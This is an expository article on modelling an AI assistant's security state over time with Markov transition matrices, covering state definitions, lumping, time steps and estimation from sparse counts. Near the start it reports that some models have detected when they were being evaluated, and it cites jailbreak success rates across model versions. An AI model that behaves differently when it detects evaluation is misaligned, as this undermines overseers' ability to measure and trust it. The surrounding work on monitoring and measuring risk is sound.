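# Markov transition matrices for describing the security state of an AI system over time

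## What a security-state transition matrix is

A Markov transition matrix is a square table of probabilities that describes how a system moves between a fixed set of states. Each row is the system's current state, each column is a possible state one time step later, and each entry is the probability of moving from the row's state to the column's. For the security of an AI system, the states might be "sound", "exposed" and "breached", and the table would give the probability that a system in one state this week will be in any given state next week.

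Evaluators more often describe an AI system's security with a test score, the share of a set of attacks that succeed against it. The score describes the system on the day of the test. Afterwards, attackers find new methods, engineers patch vulnerabilities, the developer retrains the model, and someone connects it to a new tool. Banerjee and Raju (2026) argue against treating risk as a fixed property of an AI system. In *CENTRY*, a proposed method for tracking AI risk after deployment, they list software updates, new datasets, hardware changes and contact with other AI systems among the things that keep changing it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, add that tests before release mostly run in controlled settings and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. They call for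 repeated testing after deployment.

Safety scores for one version of a model seem to be a poor guide to the next. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put the same 726 hostile prompts to four models and then to their successors. GPT-4o produced harmful content on 6.7% of the prompts with images and 4.3% of the text-only ones; for GPT-5 the figures were 27.4% and 26.2%. Claude Sonnet's rate rose from under 3% to about 20%, while the Pixtral models improved but remained the most vulnerable. The paper's summary gives smaller rises, 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, so the direction of the change is safer to rely on than its size. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Google's Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Three runs per model are enough to suggest only the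 direction of change, but an evaluator who had tested Gemma 2 and assumed steady progress would have been wrong about Gemma 3.

Repeating the test gives a series of readings. A transition matrix is one way to describe how each reading leads to the next.

### States and probabilities

A security state is one of a finite list of mutually exclusive conditions, so that at any moment the system is in exactly one of them. The transition probability from state i to state j is the chance of being in j at the next time step, given i now:

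pᵢⱼ = Pr(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ = i)

Here Xₜ is the state at time t. The transition matrix P contains all of these probabilities, and each row sums to 1 because the system must be in one of the states at the next step. Reliability engineers also use transition matrices. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses operational, minor failure, major failure and repair as its sample states.

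Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant built on a language model and reviews its security once a week. The assistant is Sound (S) when nobody has a working attack against it, Exposed (E) when a working attack exists but nobody has used it yet, and Breached (B) when an attack has succeeded and the company has not yet recovered. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| State this week | S next week | E next week | B next week |
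|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (S) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Exposed (E) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Breached (B) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

An exposed assistant has a 60% chance of being sound again by next week, a 35% chance of staying exposed and a 5% chance of a breach. The zeros are assumptions too. The zero in the top row assumes that no attacker can find and exploit a new weakness between weekly reviews, and the zero in the bottom row assumes that a clean-up always fixes the weakness that allowed the breach. Both assumptions are debatable, and anyone modelling a real system would have to defend them. The company must also know which state the assistant is in, which is often uncertain. Hidden Markov models address this by inferring the state from imperfect signals such as alerts.

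Now take an assistant that starts in S. After one week it is in S with probability 0.95, in E with 0.05 and in B with 0. For the second week, multiply the chance of each of these positions by the entries in its row and add up by destination:

- S: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 + 0 × 0.50 = 0.9325
- E: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.35 + 0 × 0 = 0.065
- B: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.50 = 0.0025

The three results sum to 1, as they should. The probability of B is one in 400, because the only route there is exposure in the first week followed by a breach in the second. An assistant that starts in E has more ways to reach B. The same arithmetic gives it probabilities of 0.805 for S, 0.1525 for E and 0.0425 for B, so it is 17 times as likely to be in breach after two weeks. Multiplying P by itself gives the two-week probabilities for every starting state, and the t-th power of P gives them for t weeks.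 Risk figures such as the expected time to a first breach can be calculated from the same matrix.

### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

The calculation never asks how the assistant came to be in its present state. That is the Markov property: the next state depends only on the present one. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), a study of operators in nuclear power plants, gives the standard formula:

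Pr(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ = i, Xₜ₋₁, …, X₀) = Pr(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ = i)

In the example, an assistant that has been exposed for twenty weeks faces the same 0.05 chance of a breach next week as one that became exposed this week. This may not hold for real systems. Attackers have had longer to learn about an old vulnerability, but one that nobody has used in twenty weeks may interest few of them. An analyst can split E into "newly exposed" and "long exposed", or use a semi-Markov process, in which the time spent in a state may follow any distribution.

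A chain is time-homogeneous if the same matrix holds at every step. This assumption is separate from the Markov property, under which the next state depends on the present state but not on earlier ones. Karbowski, Malinowski and colleagues (2019) describe a security model in which the chance of moving to a given state may depend on outside values at each stage, such as emerging threats, possible failures of supporting services, or actions that strengthen the system's security. The model keeps the Markov property, but its chain is non-homogeneous because the matrix changes from stage to stage.

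Homogeneity seems the harder assumption to maintain for AI systems, since a new model or tool could change every row at once. *Statistical Scenario Modelling* handles such a change by substituting the affected rows or columns of P when AI takes over part of a process. Rows are easier to replace, because changing a single column generally leaves rows that no longer sum to 1.

An absorbing state is one that the system can never leave. The table above has none, because a breached assistant has an even chance of being sound a week later. If the bottom row were 0, 0, 1, B would be absorbing. S and E would then be transient states, meaning that the system would eventually leave them for good.

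Whether "breached" should have an exit depends on what the word means. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies a transition matrix to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions. It makes its "violated" state absorbing because "You cannot unleak data or unsend an email." That reasoning is hard to dispute if "breached" means that records have escaped at some point. If it means that an intruder currently has control, the company can throw the intruder out, so the state should have an exit.

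Sometimes an exit from a state is added for a purely mathematical reason. *Differential Privacy for Markov Chain State Trajectories* (2026) borrows a nine-state matrix of yearly moves between credit ratings and adds a one-in-10,000 chance of recovery from default, because the analysis requires every state to be reachable from every other. The addition is harmless over a few years, but over the very long run, the share of time a firm spends in default would depend heavily on the probability chosen.

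### What "overall" covers and what it discards

The matrix describes the whole system as being in one overall security state, instead of listing its vulnerabilities. A chapter of the computer security book *Information Assurance* separates static methods, which examine how engineers built a system and what kinds of vulnerability it may contain, from dynamic methods, which examine how people operate it and how it behaves in its environment. Transition matrices are a dynamic method. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, argues for a similar shift away from isolated vulnerabilities, partly because failures spread between systems that share models and data, and partly because an organisation's ability to detect and contain an attack is itself a security property. A list of vulnerabilities has no natural place for that ability, but the example matrix represents it with the 0.60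 and the 0.50 in the first column.

The states leave out detail. An assistant with one open hole and an assistant with thirty are both in E, with the same row of probabilities. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, give an example of what a summary can hide. They scored the security controls of five open-source AI projects and worked out how feasible each attack technique in a catalogue would be against them. Then they set a chosen group of controls to full strength and repeated the assessment. Their summary index fell from 198 to 184 for KServe and from 324 to 266 for Cassava Example. The worst-case risk from any single technique did not change, because the controls that would have blocked the worst techniques were outside the chosen group. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so the improvement in the index could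 easily mislead. A state model can mislead in the same way if it defines "sound" by an average.

Huang and colleagues also decline to estimate how often attacks happen. Their feasibility levels run from 0 to 3 and are not probabilities, so they cannot serve as entries in a transition matrix. A list of missing controls has the advantage that, unlike a transition matrix, it requires no guess about attackers' behaviour, but it does not give the probability of a breach by next month.

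A transition matrix also omits the kind of harm and its severity. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their model predicts how likely a violation is but not its type. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, which is each outcome's probability times the damage it does, summed over all outcomes. A transition matrix supplies only the probabilities, so calculating risk this way requires separate values for the damage.

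### Security and safety

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish security from safety by intent. Security is a system's resilience to deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, while safety is its avoidance of unintended harm. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental corruption. But an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical system can be well defended against intruders but still give biased results.

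AI papers often ignore the distinction between safety and security. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. The studies of Gemma and of the multimodal models use the terms "safety" and "harmlessness", but they measure how often a hostile prompt succeeds, which is at least partly a matter of security under Lin and colleagues' definitions. By contrast, the typical case in *SafetyDrift* is an agent that reads customer records and then emails them outside the company while doing what its user asked. Confidentiality is a classic security concern, but "safety" is the right word here because there is no adversary.

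The matrix algebra is the same for safety and security, and what Dhodapkar and Pishori call a safety state or a risk level can be treated as a security state. But time-homogeneity is a stronger assumption for security than for safety, because adversaries adapt. Line noise does not adapt to the checksum, so a frequency measured last year may well hold this year. If the company in the example publishes a new defence, however, the 0.05 chance of moving from S to E may fall for a month and then climb as attackers work around it.

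### Three time scales

Interpreting a transition probability requires knowing how long a step is. A 5% chance of a security problem per step is alarming if each step is one action by an agent that takes twenty actions in an afternoon. If each step is a new model release, the same 5% may take years to matter.

Work on AI systems uses three time scales. The shortest is the step within a task, where each action by an agent, such as opening a file or sending a request, can change the state. The runs in *SafetyDrift* lasted 2 to 25 steps. The S/E/B example uses a scale of days or weeks, over which attackers probe a deployed system and its owners patch it.

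On the longest scale, one step is a change from one model version to the next. Researchers can then follow individual test items and count how many move from safe to unsafe or back. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compared two versions of the Qwen model on 812 combinations of a task and the software that runs the agent. On 310 of them, the older version was compromised at least once and the newer one never was; on five, the reverse was true. Comparing only the two totals would show 305 fewer compromised combinations and hide the five where only the newer version was compromised. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip", and warns that these can occur even when the average clearly improves.

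## Choosing the states and the time step

Before estimating any probability, an analyst must decide what counts as the system, which states it can be in, what evidence puts it in each state, which states it can leave, and how long one step lasts. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Yigit, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) starts its account of Markov reliability analysis with the list of states, normal and failed. For an AI system, it is safer to decide what counts as the system first, because a language model rarely runs alone.

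### The boundary and the states

For the customer-support assistant, a reasonable boundary includes the model, its written instructions, the tools it can call, the customer records it can read and the servers that host it. Customers' devices and the supplier that trains the model are outside the boundary. An attack on the supplier therefore has no state of its own and appears only as a higher probability of moving from Sound to Exposed. A company that trains its own model would have reason to widen the boundary and add states for retraining.

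In *Quantitative System-Level Security Verification of the IoV Infrastructure*, Lauinger, Aslam and colleagues (2021) drew a boundary of this kind around the location services of internet-connected cars. They sorted its contents into data, software, networking and hardware so they could match each attack with the part it affects. For simplicity, they treated a car and its attached devices as one domain, because both have the same connectivity requirements and the devices connect to the car's own network.

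The example's three states are flawed in practice because no company can verify that its assistant is Sound, meaning that nobody has a working attack against it. A company can verify only that its own tests found no such attack and that nobody has reported one. The table below splits each of S, E and B in two and gives criteria that a reviewer can check.

| State | Evidence | Part of |
|---|---|---|
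| Sound | This week's attack tests ran and none worked, every safeguard is on, and no alert is open | S |
| Weakened | A safeguard is off, the tests did not run or an alert is open, but nobody has shown a working attack | S |
| Private bypass | A tester or outside researcher has reproduced a working attack, and its details are not public | E |
| Public bypass | A published attack works against the assistant | E |
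| Intrusion | Logs confirm a successful attack, and the company has not yet shut the attacker out | B |
| Recovering | The attacker is out, but the clean-up is unfinished | B |

An assistant can meet two criteria at once, for instance if an intruder is active while a bypass is public. To keep the states mutually exclusive, the reviewer assigns Intrusion whenever its criterion holds, and otherwise the lowest row that fits. The list must also cover every case. It is tempting to add a state called "unknown", but that would describe the reviewers' knowledge and not the assistant's condition. Here a week without tests counts as Weakened, so missing evidence never makes the assistant look sound. (A model of an agent working through a task needs a state for a finished task as well.)

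When the states are defined by observable criteria, the probability of moving from Sound to Private bypass is the probability of discovering a weakness, which may have existed for months. If an attacker keeps a method secret, the assistant stays classified as Sound until someone finds an intrusion in the logs. It can then move directly from S to B, so the zero probability for that move in the example becomes harder to justify.

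All six states have exits, but an analyst might choose to remove the exits from one, making it absorbing. *The Utility of Multistate Models*, a guide for medical researchers, points out that a state can be absorbing by nature, as death is, or because of the research question. If the company only wants to know the time until the first breach, it can make Intrusion absorbing and drop Recovering, even though in practice the company would recover.

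### The cost of detail

The three-state matrix has six probabilities to estimate, two per row, because each row sums to 1. The six-state matrix has thirty. If the company tracks ten components separately, each sound, exposed or breached, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, and the matrix has about 3.5 billion entries. Weekly reviews supply 52 transitions a year, so almost every row would have no data.

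If the components were independent, ten separate three-state matrices would be enough, with 60 probabilities in total. Independence is unlikely, because an attacker can use one compromised component to reach the next.

Medical researchers face the same trade-off. *Using Multistate Models and Qualitative Interviews to Comprehensively Characterize Substance Use Disorder*, a study protocol on addiction care, calls for states specific enough to act on but few enough to estimate accurately. It combines three settings with five types of service to get 15 preliminary care states. For the assistant, a sensible rule is to split a state only when the company would respond differently to the two parts or when they are likely to develop differently. The Weakened state meets the first condition because someone needs to turn the safeguard back on.

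### Merging states without losing the Markov property

Mathematicians call the merging of states lumping. It typically destroys the Markov property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes. John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell worked out when it does not, and *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem. For any two groups A and B, every state in A must have the same total probability of moving into B:

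Σⱼ∈B pᵢⱼ = Σⱼ∈B pₖⱼ for all states i and k in A

The individual probabilities can differ as long as the totals match. Take the two halves of Exposed, with E₁ for a private bypass and E₂ for a public one, and leave S and B whole. Here are two invented cases:

| Case | From | To S | To E₁ | To E₂ | To B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | E₁ | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| | E₂ | 0.60 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
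| Condition fails | E₁ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| | E₂ | 0.30 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

In the upper case, the assistant has a 0.60 chance of moving to S from either half of E, a 0.35 chance of staying somewhere in E and a 0.05 chance of moving to B. Merging the halves gives exactly the E row of the example, and the forecast is the same whichever half the assistant was in.

In the lower case a public bypass is seven times as likely as a private one to lead to a breach. Suppose that three-quarters of new exposures begin as private. Their average chance of a breach in the next week is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.05, and their average chances of moving to S and staying in E are 0.60 and 0.35, so the merged row again looks like the example's. A week later, 0.75 × 0.20 = 15% of these exposures are in E₁ (private) and 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.56 = 20% are in E₂ (public). More than half of the assistants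 still exposed now have a public bypass, up from a quarter, and their average chance of a breach in the following week is 8.9%. If they stay exposed for another week, it is 11.7%. The time already spent in E affects the forecast, so the merged process is not Markov, and a fixed 0.05 would understate the danger of long exposures.

The theorem covers every starting distribution. According to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), when the condition fails, the merged process is non-Markov for some starting distributions, but perhaps not all.

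Symmetry can reduce the number of states. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* uses a weather model in which exchanging "rain" and "snow" leaves the transition matrix unchanged, so the two can merge into "bad weather". Likewise, if the ten components were interchangeable, the analyst would need to know only how many were at each level, which would reduce 59,049 states to 66. Scoring the levels 0, 1 and 2 and keeping only the total would leave 21. *Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements* (2026) examines merging by sums like this one. The sum is guaranteed to be Markov only if all states with the same total have the same probability of moving to any given total. The assistant probably would not meet this condition, because a total of 2 could mean one breached component or two exposed ones, and the system is unlikely to develop the same way from both.

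Kemeny and Snell's condition works well for checking a proposed grouping of states, but it is a poor way to find one because the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the number of states, as Jacobi and Görnerup (2007) point out in *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*. Six states can be grouped in 203 ways, and ten in 115,975. Jacobi and Görnerup's method uses the eigenvectors of the transition matrix to search for groups, but it requires the full matrix, which an analyst with too many states cannot estimate.

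In practice, the analyst uses knowledge of the system to propose merging two states, then checks the proposal against counts of past transitions. *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling*, written for health economists, treats merging two states as a claim that their outward transition probabilities are equal. The analyst fits one model with separate rows for the two states and another with a shared row, then compares them by Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The paper also requires the two states to have equal costs. A similar condition applies in security, where two states with the same chance of a breach should stay separate if a breach would expose one customer's record in one state and every customer's in the other.

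### How long a step should be

Very short steps make every state look permanent. *Analyzing Dyadic Sequence Data* gives the example of employment measured every second, where the chance of still having the same job at the next step is close to 1. Similarly, if an exposed assistant leaves E at a constant rate and has a 35% chance of staying there for a whole week without a break, its chance of staying is 86% for a day and 99.4% for an hour.

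Converting a matrix from one step to another is less simple, because several moves can fit into a longer step. The example's weekly matrix has a zero from S to B, but with a daily step an assistant could become exposed on Monday and suffer a breach on Tuesday. No daily matrix raised to the seventh power gives the weekly matrix exactly. The zeros apply to the weekly step, so an analyst who changes the step has to reconsider them.

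Repair times give a rough guide to the length of the time step. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) found that patches for publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities took a median of 34 days to create. At that pace, a weekly step gives about five observations per repair, while most daily reviews would find nothing new. But breaches can happen much faster than repairs, and the step has to be short enough to record them.

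### Discrete, continuous and semi-Markov time

A discrete-time chain suits evidence that arrives on a schedule, such as a weekly review. If logs record the moment of each change, a continuous-time chain fits better. It replaces per-step probabilities with rates, such as 0.1 exposures a week, and allows a change at any instant.

Both kinds of chain are memoryless, because under the Markov property the chance of leaving a state does not depend on the time already spent in it. The time spent in a state therefore follows a geometric distribution in discrete time and an exponential one in continuous time, as *Analysis of sojourn time distributions for semi-Markov models* (2022) explains. Long stays are rare under these distributions. With a 0.35 chance of staying in E each week, only about one exposure in 36,000 would last more than ten further weeks.

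Patching times rarely follow an exponential distribution. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Sight, Still at Risk*, measured how long vulnerabilities lasted in Maven, a large collection of Java software. Where the flaw was in the software itself, the mean time to a fix was 215 days and the median was 65, below the 149 days that an exponential distribution with the same mean would give. Where software inherited the flaw through ten layers of other people's code, the mean was 2,075 days and the median was 1,822, above the 1,438 that an exponential would give.

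A goodness-of-fit test on the Maven data rejected the exponential and Weibull distributions and accepted the gamma and log-normal. AIC instead ranks the Weibull first and the log-normal last, below the exponential. The means and medians are better evidence against memoryless waiting, but which distribution should replace the exponential remains unsettled. The Maven data also describe delays in conventional software, whereas a company might block an attack on its assistant within hours by changing a filter, so the figures should not be used in its matrix without adjustment.

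The skew is even larger in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026). Across 1,672 resolved issues from Apache software projects, the mean resolution time was 10.7 times the median, compared with 1.44 times for an exponential distribution. Issues took about three times as long to resolve where new work arrived at least as fast as developers finished existing work. The paper does not attribute the delays to queues alone, but an analyst who sees the same pattern could define the states to include the backlog.

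A semi-Markov process can model such delays. It keeps a transition matrix for where the system goes next, which *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) calls the embedded Markov chain, and adds a distribution for how long each move takes. *All Infections are Not Created Equal* (2021) uses a semi-Markov process to predict attacks by infected computers, because defenders need to know both whether and when an attack will come. The added distributions have to be estimated too, and forecasting is harder because the analyst has to know how long the system has been in its present state, and powers of the matrix no longer give the probabilities for later weeks.

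Splitting a state is often an easier remedy. In the lower case of the lumping table, the chance of remaining exposed rises from 35% in the first week to 44% in the second, even though E₁ and E₂ are each memoryless. Two ordinary states can produce some of the long tail, but not all of it. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, found heavy-tailed patching times in a dataset of over 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. They proved that such times make the number of unpatched vulnerabilities depend on its distant past, with correlations that fade polynomially. In a chain with finitely many states, correlations fade exponentially, which is much faster. Extra states can approximate the slower fading for a year or two, which is probably enough for most decisions about an AI assistant.

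### Signs of a poor design

An analyst can find some faults in a set of states before estimating any probabilities. If no log, test or report could distinguish two states, reviewers will have to guess which one the system is in. "An attacker is preparing" may be true and important, but it cannot be a state in an ordinary chain unless someone can detect the preparation. If nobody can, the analyst can merge it with a neighbouring state or use a hidden Markov model.

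Vague criteria cause reviewers to disagree. With clear criteria, two reviewers who independently assign states to the same past weeks should nearly always agree. The raw agreement rate is misleadingly high when most weeks are Sound, because two people who each label 90% of weeks Sound at random will, on average, agree at least 81% of the time. Agreement on the weeks that either reviewer placed in another state is more informative. Disagreement on those weeks also distorts the matrix, because a change of reviewer can look like a change in the assistant.

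If the time step is too long, the data can miss short breaches. For example, if an attacker breaks into an exposed assistant on Tuesday and the company removes the attacker, restores the data and closes the hole by Friday, the weekly reviews record only E followed by S. The week then counts towards the 0.60 chance of a successful repair, so the defences look better than they are. Comparing the weekly states with the dates in the incident log will reveal such cases, and if there are more than a few, the company needs a shorter step or a continuous-time model.

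## Estimating the transition probabilities

Once reviewers have labelled every past week with a state, estimating the matrix is mostly a matter of counting. Suppose the company's records contain 40 weeks in which the assistant was Exposed. In the week that followed, it was Sound 24 times, still Exposed 14 times and Breached twice. Dividing each count by 40 gives 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, which is the E row of the example matrix. In general,

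p̂ᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of recorded moves out of state i (a stay counts as a move from i to i), and the hat marks an estimate.

### Counting known transitions

The formula gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that no other probabilities would make the recorded history more likely. Under the Markov property, the probability of a history is a product with one factor per transition. The E row contributes p(S)²⁴ × p(E)¹⁴ × p(B)², where p(S), p(E) and p(B) are its three entries. Its logarithm is

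24 log p(S) + 14 log p(E) + 2 log p(B)

and the analyst wants the largest value of this sum for which the three entries add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one entry to another gains nothing, so the slopes 24/p(S), 14/p(E) and 2/p(B) must be equal. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the counts. Each row has its own entries, so the analyst can estimate the rows separately.

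Liu, Allen and Roychowdhury (2019), in *Cyber vulnerability maintenance policies that address the incomplete nature of inspection*, applied the formula to monthly vulnerability scans of computers at a large university. A computer's state was the severity of its worst known vulnerability: Low, Medium, High or Critical. For Linux machines with automatic patching, the records included 17,529 transitions that started at Low. The machine stayed at Low in 16,075 of them, moved to Medium in 1,404, to High in 35 and to Critical in 15. The estimated probabilities of these transitions are 0.917, 0.080, 0.002 and 0.0009, respectively.

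Pooling transitions from many machines is the quickest way to get large counts, but it assumes that all the machines follow the same matrix. Liu and colleagues print a sample of 20 machines, six of which stayed at Medium for all 21 months. The resulting 120 Medium-to-Medium transitions may reflect a few flaws that nobody could patch rather than the prospects of a typical Medium machine. Pooling weeks from before and after a change of model likewise assumes that the matrix stayed the same.

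### Margins of error and sample sizes

Two breaches are thin evidence for a probability of 0.05. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a proportion p̂ observed in n trials:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, 2 breaches in 40 exposed weeks give a Wilson interval from about 0.014 to 0.165. The better-known method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.018 to 0.118, which includes impossible negative probabilities. The upper end of the Wilson interval is about twelve times the lower end, and any risk figure that depends on this entry is uncertain as a result. Large datasets have the same problem with rare moves. The 15 moves from Low to Critical in the university data give an interval from 0.0005 to 0.0014, despite the 17,529 trials.

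A move that never appears in the records may still be possible. If a direct move from S to B has probability p each week, the chance of seeing none in n sound weeks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of roughly 3/n. After 52 sound weeks without a direct breach, the company can conclude only that the weekly chance is probably below 0.06. The zero in the top row of the example is therefore an assumption, because a year of records could not establish it. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take about 3,000 sound weeks, or 58 years of records from one assistant.

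Hoeffding's inequality lets an analyst work out how much data to collect before seeing any of it. To bring an estimate within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

visits to the state. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, n is 738. That covers one probability, and fixing all three entries of a row at once takes 958 visits. The visits must be to the state in question, so the rarest state determines how long data collection lasts. An assistant that follows the example matrix spends about 7% of its weeks in E, or fewer than four a year. It would take some 200 years to supply 738 exposed weeks, and even the 40 weeks in the example would take eleven.

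Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds whatever the true probability is. For a probability near 0.05, the usual normal approximation gives the same margin with only 73 visits. But a margin of 0.05 around 0.05 runs from zero to 0.10, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 1,800 visits, so a company with one assistant is unlikely to estimate the E row well from its own history.

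### Smoothing sparse counts

Suppose the company has seen only four exposed weeks, of which three led to S, one to E and none to B. The count estimate for a breach is zero, and a model with that entry would treat an exposed assistant as perfectly safe. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the count of every permitted transition before dividing. The choice of constant matters a great deal here:

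| Constant added | To S | To E | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

With the same four weeks of data, the estimated breach probability is 2% or 14%, depending on the constant the analyst chose. With the full 40 weeks, the same two constants give 5.2% and 7.0%, so the choice matters less as data accumulate. An entry should stay at zero if the analyst has good reason to think the transition cannot happen. The constant should be added to all other entries, including those for transitions that have not been observed.

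The theory behind smoothing is Bayesian. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over whole rows, that is, over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter aⱼ per entry, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms pⱼ raised to the power aⱼ − 1. If it describes the analyst's beliefs before seeing any data (the prior), then the beliefs afterwards also follow a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters aⱼ + nᵢⱼ. The average value of an entry is then

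(aⱼ + nᵢⱼ) / (Σₖ aₖ + nᵢ)

so the parameters work like counts from imaginary earlier weeks. Adding 1 to every count amounts to treating all possible rows as equally likely beforehand. The updated distribution also gives a range. With 2 breaches in 40 weeks and this flat prior, the breach probability lies between 0.015 and 0.162 with 95% probability, which is almost the same as the Wilson interval.

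The parameters need not be equal. A company that had run a similar assistant could use 6, 3.5 and 0.5, which is equivalent to adding ten earlier exposed weeks split in proportion to the example's probabilities. With the four new weeks, the estimates would then be 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04.

A prior can also be far too strong. Liu and colleagues treat their counts as Dirichlet parameters, but some of the counts do not appear to be observations. Under automatic patching, Medium machines improved to Low 412 times, stayed at Medium 127,519 times and got worse 815 times. The row for High machines contains the same three numbers, one column to the right. Borrowing a neighbouring row is a sensible way to fill a gap, but this one adds almost 129,000 imaginary observations, so a few hundred real ones would barely change the estimate. It would be safer to keep the borrowed proportions and scale the counts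 down to a total of ten or twenty.

### Using expert judgement

A company launching its first assistant has no record of past transitions to count. It can derive probabilities from published severity scores for vulnerabilities, or it can ask experts. In Karbowski and colleagues' model of critical services, the operator of each service supplies its probabilities. In their example, the daily chance that a hospital in its normal state has to suspend care is 0.001 if its electricity supplier is also in a normal state, 0.05 if the supplier faces a raised security risk and 0.4 if the supply has failed. They concede that such figures are subjective and coarse, and suggest preparing more and less cautious versions. They also note that a forecast for the next step requires only the transition probabilities from the present state. If the assistant is exposed today, the company can begin by asking experts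 for the probabilities in the E row.

Experts may be more comfortable giving a range than a single number. Zhumangaliyeva, Kydyralina and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Determination of Information System Security Parameters Based on Attack Graphs*, a paper in the journal of Astana IT University, combine such ranges with sparse counts in four steps:

1. Count the transitions that appear in security logs and divide by the row total.
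2. Smooth the row with a Dirichlet prior, to get p̄.
3. Find the row p that minimises ‖p − p̄‖² + λ·KL(p ‖ q), while keeping every entry inside the experts' range and the row total at 1. The first term penalises distance from the smoothed row. The second is a regularization term, which penalises departure from a chosen base row q, using a standard measure of how much two distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The weight λ sets its strength.
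4. Blend the result with the previous matrix, giving weight η to the new estimate and 1 − η to the old one.

The paper works through one row of the matrix, for an intruder who has a lasting foothold in a network. The shares of the count below are calculated from the paper's numbers.

| Intruder's next step | Experts' range | Times seen | Share of count | Smoothed | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
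| Moves to another machine | 0.20–0.45 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Hides traces | 0.05–0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Prepares to gain higher privileges | 0.25–0.50 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Fails or is stopped | 0.15–0.40 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Preparing to gain privileges ends up more likely than moving to another machine, although it appears in the logs a third as often, so the prior must have much more influence than the six observations. The paper does not state the prior, and the last column is also hard to reproduce. All four smoothed values already lie within the experts' ranges, so only the regularization term could have changed them. The paper's suggested base row spreads probability evenly over the feasible moves. That would have pulled the 0.12 up towards 0.25, but the final value is 0.11, so the paper must have used a different base row.

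The evidence for the method is a single illustrative scenario, a medium-sized company network with made-up defences. The calculated chance that an intruder reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps falls from 0.62 to 0.41 with tighter privileges and network separation, and to 0.29 when monitoring is also improved. Zhumangaliyeva and colleagues also compare their method with plain counts and with the midpoints of the experts' ranges, and rate it highest for stability. But their comparison table contains ratings such as "High" and "Moderate" without measurements, and they leave tests on real incidents to future work. Stability is also a weak argument for an estimate, because a stable estimate can still be wrong. The scenario shows that the procedure produces usable numbers from very little data, but it doesn't show whether those numbers are accurate.

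The blending step makes the estimate slow to respond to sudden change, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the true chance of moving from E to B jumps from 0.05 to 0.20 after someone publishes an attack. With η = 0.1 and a weekly update, the estimate would take seven weeks to get halfway from 0.05 to 0.20, even if each week's new data gave a value of exactly 0.20.

### Matrices whose entries are ranges

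Zhumangaliyeva and colleagues start with ranges but end with single numbers, so the result doesn't show how little the analyst knows. The analyst could instead carry the uncertainty through the calculation to the result.

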